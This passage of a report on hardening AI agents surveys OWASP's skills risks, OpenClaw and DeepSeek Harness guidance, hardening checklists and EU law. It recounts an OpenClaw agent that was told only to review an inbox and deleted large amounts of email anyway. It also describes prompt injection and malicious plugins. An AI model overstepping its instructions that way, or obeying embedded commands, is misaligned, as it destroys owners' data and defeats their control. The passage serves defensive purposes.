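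The agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further, since they also recommend human approval before resetting systems or deleting critical records. They report no tests of their recommendations, so the guidance is expert judgement.

### OWASP's list and OpenClaw's documentation

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), an early version (0.5), covers skills in more detail. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The list rates malicious skills and compromised distribution as critical risks. The high risks are excessive privileges, misleading descriptions, unsafe loading of skill files and weak isolation. The medium risks are unverified updates, poor scanning, lack of oversight within organisations, and moving skills between products that enforce different limits.

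OWASP recommends that publishers sign their skills and request few permissions, that platforms scan skills and verify publishers, and that users check sources and review what they have installed. It also proposes a common format for listing the exact files and web addresses a skill needs. By default, the format forbids changes to the agent's memory and identity files.

A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is harmless. The ClawHavoc attackers could have signed all their skills. Signing would have hindered them only if the registry had also verified their identities, making it harder to replace a banned account.

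OWASP's list is more useful as a checklist than as a source of figures. It states that simple pattern matching missed 13.4% of skills with critical issues, but Snyk actually found that 13.4% of all the skills it examined had a critical issue.

The July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Security* page advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to consider the model last. It includes a strict configuration that keeps the gateway local and blocks shell commands and file access, so the agent can do little besides exchange messages until the owner adds tools back one at a time. An audit command finds risky settings but can automatically fix only a few, such as open group chats and loose file permissions.

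The page also recommends having a separate agent without dangerous tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. The summary is safer in fixed fields than in free text, as with the split mailbox assistant described earlier.

The biggest disagreement is over default settings. OWASP wants skills to run in a container unless the owner explicitly chooses otherwise, and the six agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking. Yet the November version of OpenClaw's *Security* page calls the defaults "conservative" and tells owners who keep them that they are "in good shape". That is fair for the settings that control who can reach the agent, but an owner could easily think it also applies to what the agent can do. An earlier version of the page was more candid and said that no set-up is "perfectly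 secure".

### A hardening list for a personal agent

The lists below combine this advice with the evidence from earlier sections. "Measured" means somebody tested the step or something close to it. "Incidents" means the step would have prevented or limited a known accident, attack or demonstrated flaw. "Advice" means experts recommend the step, but neither kind of evidence supports it.

| Order | Step | Risk it reduces | Support |
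|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update the agent software and keep it updated | Attacks through published flaws | Incidents |
| 2 | Keep the control interface on the local address with a long token, and approve only the owner's chat accounts | Strangers giving the agent orders | Incidents |
| 3 | Run the agent on a spare machine or under a separate user account | Theft of passwords and damage to personal files | Incidents |
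| 4 | Keep a backup that the agent cannot reach | Permanent loss of files | Incidents |
| 5 | Grant read-only access where possible, and don't combine private data, outside text and outgoing messages in one agent | Theft through prompt injection, unwanted deletion | Measured for limits on tool calls; incidents for read-only access |
| 6 | Install few plugins, reject any that a scanner flags, and pin the rest | Malicious plugins and harmful updates | Measured for scanners; incidents for pinning |
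| 7 | Require confirmation for actions that cannot be undone | Mistakes and obvious attacks | Measured, but weak on its own |
| 8 | Use a strong, recent model | Prompt injection in text | Measured, but little help against harmful scripts |

The first four steps come first because they take little effort and don't depend on the model's judgement.

OWASP describes an incident that illustrates the fifth step. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to review an email inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted large amounts of email before somebody stopped the program. If the agent had had read-only access, the mail service would have blocked the deletions regardless of the model's output.

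Asking owners to confirm actions is low on the list because people approve most requests, even dangerous ones. Owners will probably be more attentive if they are asked only about deletions and payments, but nobody has tested this over months of normal use.

### A hardening list for an organisation

An organisation's first steps are to decide what to use agents for and to find those already in use, because it has to protect other people's data and may have agents it doesn't know about.

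| Order | Step | Risk it reduces | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose low-risk tasks with reversible effects, judged by everything the agent can reach | Serious damage from any failure | Advice |
| 2 | List every agent with its plugins, account grants and responsible person | Forgotten agents and grants | Incidents |
| 3 | Give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials | Use of stolen tokens | Incidents |
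| 4 | Isolate agents that serve different groups, and limit their network access | Theft and spread between systems | Measured in small tests for network limits; advice for separate groups |
| 5 | Install plugins from an internal list, and verify the installed version | Poisoned plugins and updates | Incidents |
| 6 | Require human approval for high-impact actions, with the consequence stated | Harmful actions that look routine | Measured in one small experiment |
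| 7 | Store logs out of the agents' reach, and practise shutting an agent down | Slow or incomplete recovery | Advice for logs; incidents for shutdown |
| 8 | Extend access in stages | Failures nobody foresaw | Advice |

The Vercel break-in is the clearest support for the second and third steps. A shutdown plan has to tell staff to look for background programs before revoking credentials, because malware such as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm can cause damage in response to the revocation.

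For the fourth step, OpenClaw considers one shared agent acceptable for a company team whose members trust each other. The agent should have its own machine, user account and browser profile, with no personal accounts signed in. If people don't trust each other, giving them different roles on the same gateway is not enough. OpenClaw's *Trust model* calls these roles "collaboration guardrails" and recommends a separate gateway for each customer or organisation.

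### Do people follow the advice?

Indirect evidence suggests that many owners don't follow security advice. In early 2026, most exposed OpenClaw instances still lacked the fix for the flaw that leaked the gateway's token. Owners who expose their gateway may be less careful than others, so the share of all instances without the fix could be lower. Counts of exposed instances are too inconsistent to show whether owners later took the advice.

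OWASP describes two Claude Code flaws that let a project's settings files run commands or steal a key. Anthropic fixed them in October 2025 and January 2026, but OWASP reports that months passed before the public learned of them, so some owners had no obvious reason to update quickly. Distributors can also delay updates. Starry Hope's *DeepSeek Harness Coding Agent on Omarchy* (2026) found in November that Omarchy, a Linux-based operating system, installed a version of DeepSeek's agent older than the newest preview.

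Permissions are often broad, as Anthropic's figures on Claude Code users showed. Companies may not be better prepared. OWASP cites a Cisco report in which only 34% of enterprises had AI-specific security controls.

None of this measures the effect of the advice. That would require comparing similar owners who did and did not receive it, or recording owners' settings before and after they received it.

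### The dispute over responsibility

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, leaves most precautions to users of its open-source programming agent, Harness. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* tells them to run Harness in a dedicated virtual machine or container and to require human approval for any significant change. It also tells them to install only plugins, skills and MCP servers that come from trusted sources and "have been reviewed", but does not specify who should review them.

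It also warns that the agent may follow commands embedded in content even when they conflict with its task. *DeepSeek Harness prompt injection by design*, by the software company Hyrax, unfairly reads this as describing an "intended operating mode". The sentence appears among security warnings and discloses a weakness that all such agents share to some degree. The better criticism is that the warning does not fix the weakness.

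There is a good case for leaving these choices to users, because only the owner knows what an agent is for, which files matter and how much risk is acceptable. Vendor approval of plugins may also create false confidence. ClawHub's page for one plugin, OpenClaw's *Security audit*, gives a benign verdict but also instructions for users to review the plugin's access. Strict central control can also prevent useful experiments. Harness is a preview for developers, and DeepSeek says even its sandbox is a plugin that users can replace.

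However, Harness is used by far more people than a small group of experts. Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) reports DeepSeek's figures of 1.54 million users on 4 November, about 35,000 community plugins, and about 60% of active users who had created or installed at least one. That is up to 924,000 people. If each spent ten minutes reviewing a single plugin, they would spend about 154,000 hours in total. Reviewing all 35,000 plugins once at the same pace would take about 5,800 hours. New versions would add to that, and some users wrote their own plugins, but shared review would clearly take much less time. DeepSeek plans an official plugin store but has not announced a date.

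The case for vendor responsibility is strongest where users cannot protect themselves. People who pinned plugins before the Plugin4Shell fixes had no practical way to know that their agent skipped the version check. It can also be hard to tell what a privacy setting does. *DeepSeek Harness Keeps Uploading Your Sessions After You Turn Telemetry Off* (2026), a blog post that quotes DeepSeek's code and documentation, finds that the documented opt-out stops only one of four default uploads. The session log, which includes prompts and tool results, has a separate switch.

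Vendors can also protect people who never read security advice, because a change to the software reaches every owner who updates. IT-Huset's *Phase 3 — Security*, a guide to OpenClaw, reports that version 2026.3.12 stopped loading plugins from downloaded projects unless the owner had explicitly trusted them. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* describes how version 2026.4.23 replaced a list of settings that agents were forbidden to change with a short list of settings they may change, so new sensitive settings are now protected by default.

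Companies that distribute an agent share this responsibility when they choose its settings. According to Starry Hope, Omarchy starts Harness in a mode that runs commands without asking, although DeepSeek advises having a human approve significant changes.

Unpaid maintainers have a good case against taking on these duties. They give their work away, often to companies that profit from it, and cannot offer the support a paid supplier would, even when hundreds of advisories arrive within months, as happened at OpenClaw. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) observes that without protections in the platform, a plugin's users depend entirely on its maintainer's "personal engineering discipline". If that maintainer is a volunteer who falls ill or loses a password, everyone who installed the plugin can be at risk.

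It makes sense to assign each responsibility to whoever can carry it out. Harness developers can set safe defaults, verify versions and enforce plugin permissions. Registries can verify publishers and remove malware. Owners have to choose what the agent does and which accounts it connects to. When the developers are volunteers, the companies that profit from the software are better placed to pay for the security work.

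### What the law requires

The six agencies' guidance is not binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will legally require secure default settings in most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers can agree otherwise with a business customer only for a tailor-made product. They will also have to provide security updates and take care when they build in third-party components.

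The act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, giving a first warning within 24 hours. The rule on default settings and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act requires manufacturers to assess their product's risks but does not list which settings are secure, so it is not yet clear whether an agent that runs commands without asking would comply.

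The act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it. Organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use count as "stewards". They need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be fined under the act. The OpenClaw Foundation might be a steward. DeepSeek's position is different because people who use Harness with its models pay DeepSeek for them, and the act treats earning money from other services through a software platform as a sign of commercial activity.

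The act is harder to apply to plugins. Hosting software in an open registry does not by itself make the host responsible as a seller. The act also defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether it covers a skill made only of written instructions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations that let agents handle personal data to take security measures that suit the risk and normally to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. A vendor's warning notice does not relieve them of these duties.

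A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation from the manufacturer when defective software destroys their data, but it excludes open-source software supplied non-commercially and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose commercially supplied AI agent erased family photographs might therefore have a claim, while a company that lost its production database would have to rely on its contract or other law.
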